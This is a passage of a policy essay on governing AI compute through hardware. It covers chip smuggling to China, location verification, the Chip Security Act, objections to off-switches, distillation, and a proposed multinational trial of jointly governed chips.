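Space on the chip isn't the main obstacle. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. According to the paper, though, it is doubtful that blocks this small could also hold the defences bank cards need to stop someone from extracting a key by measuring the card's power use.

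The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that chips with those features would take another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, these chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. If AI progress becomes explosive within three years, as Kokotajlo thinks likely, an early agreement would have to rely on inspectors, power meters and company records.

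### Smuggled chips and the ones already in use

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Jensen Huang saying on an earlier trip to Taiwan that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. But he later told senators, on 3 December, that he does believe smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

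The scale of chip smuggling is uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter controls, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

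How much a leak matters depends on what the controls must prevent the chips from doing. The next table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach three training limits: the 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the 10²⁶ in the earlier example of a chip rule, and MacAskill's 10²⁷. It assumes each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
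|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 140,000 | 5 hours | 3 weeks | 7 months |

MacAskill's limit could hold for years even if 10,000 chips were hidden, whereas a thousand hidden chips would break the draft treaty's limit in a month. Stricter agreements therefore need more complete control over chips. Better algorithms would also let the same hidden chips do more each year.

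A cheat could also split one training run into smaller ones. The April paper cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have been hidden as 58 runs of 10²² operations each, the size above which the draft treaty starts to require approval. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines in several continents connected by the ordinary internet, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest data centres.

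Inspections can catch missing chips, but only if the owner cooperates. Huang testified that Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose chips often sat in boxes for weeks or months. Megaspeed blocked some checks, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put it on a no-sale list. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

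An inspector can detect missing chips without opening every box. If 5% of the chips in a large shipment are missing, checking 60 chips gives about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But the inspector has to choose the 60 at random, in a way the owner can't influence.

Legally owned chips are probably a bigger gap than smuggled ones, since no AI chip in use today accepts only jointly signed rules. Suppose the world's compute doubles every year and every new chip has this restriction from now on. After four years, the old chips would make up a sixteenth of the total, but they could still do everything they can do today. An agreement would have to provide for registering the old chips, moving them into inspected buildings or buying them back.

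### Chinese chips

China's own production of AI chips is still small. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips are less energy-efficient.

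The gap between American and Huawei chips may be widening. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. His forecast compares individual chips, though, and a country with abundant electricity can partly compensate for weaker chips by using more of them.

Some of Huawei's computing power also came from Taiwan. Investigators are examining how TSMC chips ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. If restricted chips can get from TSMC to Huawei, a joint body would need records that start at the factory, before export.

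A US-led body couldn't make Huawei install guarantee processors, the added hardware that would enforce joint rules. An agreement that made China an approver might get them installed, because China would have a say over the rules and could supply its own processors for the other side to check. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and American officials would have to accept Chinese inspectors in the factories that make Nvidia's chips.

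### Access without owning a chip

A Chinese company that can rent access to a chip abroad doesn't have to smuggle one. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The chips stay where their export licences allow, so checking their location doesn't reveal the remote use. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict such access, and new Commerce Department rules also target it (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

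Jointly governed chips would handle this better than export controls do, because a limit built into the chip applies to anyone using it, wherever they are. The joint body wouldn't need to identify the customer.

Distillation is harder to stop with any rule about chips. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions, collects its answers and trains another model to imitate them. This looks like ordinary use at the level of the strong model's chips. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, from November 2026, quotes an unnamed US official saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

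If the official is right, slowing China's chip supply does less to preserve an American lead than the hardware figures suggest. But distillation has to start from a stronger model. Under a joint limit that everyone obeyed, distillation would spread abilities the limit already allowed, and the rest of the world would mostly catch up with the leaders instead of passing them.

The danger grows when one developer cheats. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a developer who secretly trains a model above the compute limit, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that stays below the limit. The smaller model's training record would look legal. Inspectors could discover the violation only by finding the larger run or noticing that the smaller model was suspiciously good.

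### What the Chip Security Act would require

As of 5 December 2026, the United States has no law requiring location verification for exported AI chips, but the Chip Security Act would create one. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the act would probably enter the Senate's defence bill with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts. On 3 December, Scott gave the last approval needed to attach all three. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so their prospects look good.

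The best-known way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds is almost certainly within 500 km. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen therefore can't appear to be in Singapore, 2,600 km away, unless somebody has extracted its secret key.

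This could be fairly cheap. The April paper cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

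Nvidia has since partly proved him right. On 30 November it said that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not whether it is in Singapore or the Malaysian city across the strait.

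The Act might require much less than this. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that under the House committee's March version, periodic inspections alone could satisfy the requirement, and that nothing requires them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move chips back before the inspection. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it.

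The Act also would not share control with anyone abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted regular certificates that every chip was accounted for, but only from companies headquartered in the United States or their subsidiaries. A Japanese or Dutch agency could run some of the timing servers just as well, and its government would then have its own evidence instead of relying on an American summary.

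### Nvidia and Beijing both object to off-switches

Location checks only report a chip's location, whereas an off-switch would let somebody disable the chip remotely. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of the same name, quotes a clause stating that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that stops chips working outside a permitted area. The document also quotes Nvidia's position: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

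Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since customers may avoid a chip that a foreign government can turn off. It also has a good technical reason, which is that if one key can disable every AI chip in the world, a hacker who steals that key can disable them all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks would open new ways to attack chips. That risk seems less worrying, since a server that only times a chip's replies doesn't need control over the chip's work.

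Chinese authorities treat the possibility of an off-switch as a security threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American politicians called for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China opposed the three bills.

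Requiring several states to sign a shutdown order would answer part of this objection, because Washington couldn't order one alone, but China could still fear a hidden flaw that only American engineers know about. To address that fear, Chinese engineers would have to inspect the design and test finished chips themselves, and Nvidia might be as reluctant to allow that as the US government.

### Do export controls help or hurt a future agreement?

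One reading of this record is that controls buy time. If Horinger is typical, China can't yet use its own chips to match the largest American training runs, so it has something to gain from a deal that lets it buy better ones. The United States could offer Blackwell chips that carry joint rules, in return for inspections and limits on both sides. That offer loses its value once Huawei catches up, so the best time to make it is probably while the gap is wide.

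On another reading, controls push China towards chips no joint body can govern, because every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones let smuggling continue. Nvidia has stopped selling even the H200 chips it had licences for and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Chinese customers still bought $2.4 billion of its less advanced chips last quarter, however.

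Both effects can occur, and which is stronger depends on how the United States uses the time. The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, which is also the shortest estimate for developing governed chips. If governments spent those months building and testing such chips, the ban could lead to an agreement. But the three bills, as Faisal describes them, contain restrictions and no offer to China. Under that approach, China would have more of its own chips when the ban ended and no more reason to accept joint rules.

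### What a trial of jointly governed chips would have to show

Governments could test joint control on a small scale before relying on it. For example, the United States, China and the Netherlands could each hold a key to the same 1,000 chips in Malaysia, which would host the chips but hold no key. To be informative, the trial should include Chinese-made chips as well as Nvidia's.

Each government's engineers would try to bypass the controls on chips they could take apart. If 30 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and it would take about 300 failures to lower that limit to 1%. Real attackers also learn from one another's mistakes, so the organisers should publish each method that came close and let the next team start from there.

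The trial would also have to measure how much the added hardware slows ordinary work, which published designs have not established. The organisers could secretly unplug 50 chips and see how long the inspectors took to notice. They could also compare the chips' own counts of operations with the building's electricity meter readings.

Then one approver should, without warning the others, refuse to sign an update. The chips would need to keep doing permitted work under the old rules while the other two approvers followed their agreed procedure. Nobody should be able to bypass the refusal by contacting Nvidia.

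The hardest test is whether the controls can bind the United States itself. At some point in the trial, an American company should ask to use the chips for a large training run that the US government supports and the other two approvers reject. If the chips block the run and the company gives up, the hardware works. But a trial with 1,000 chips can't show whether the US government would tamper with them if the run really mattered, because it would have hundreds of thousands of other chips to use instead.
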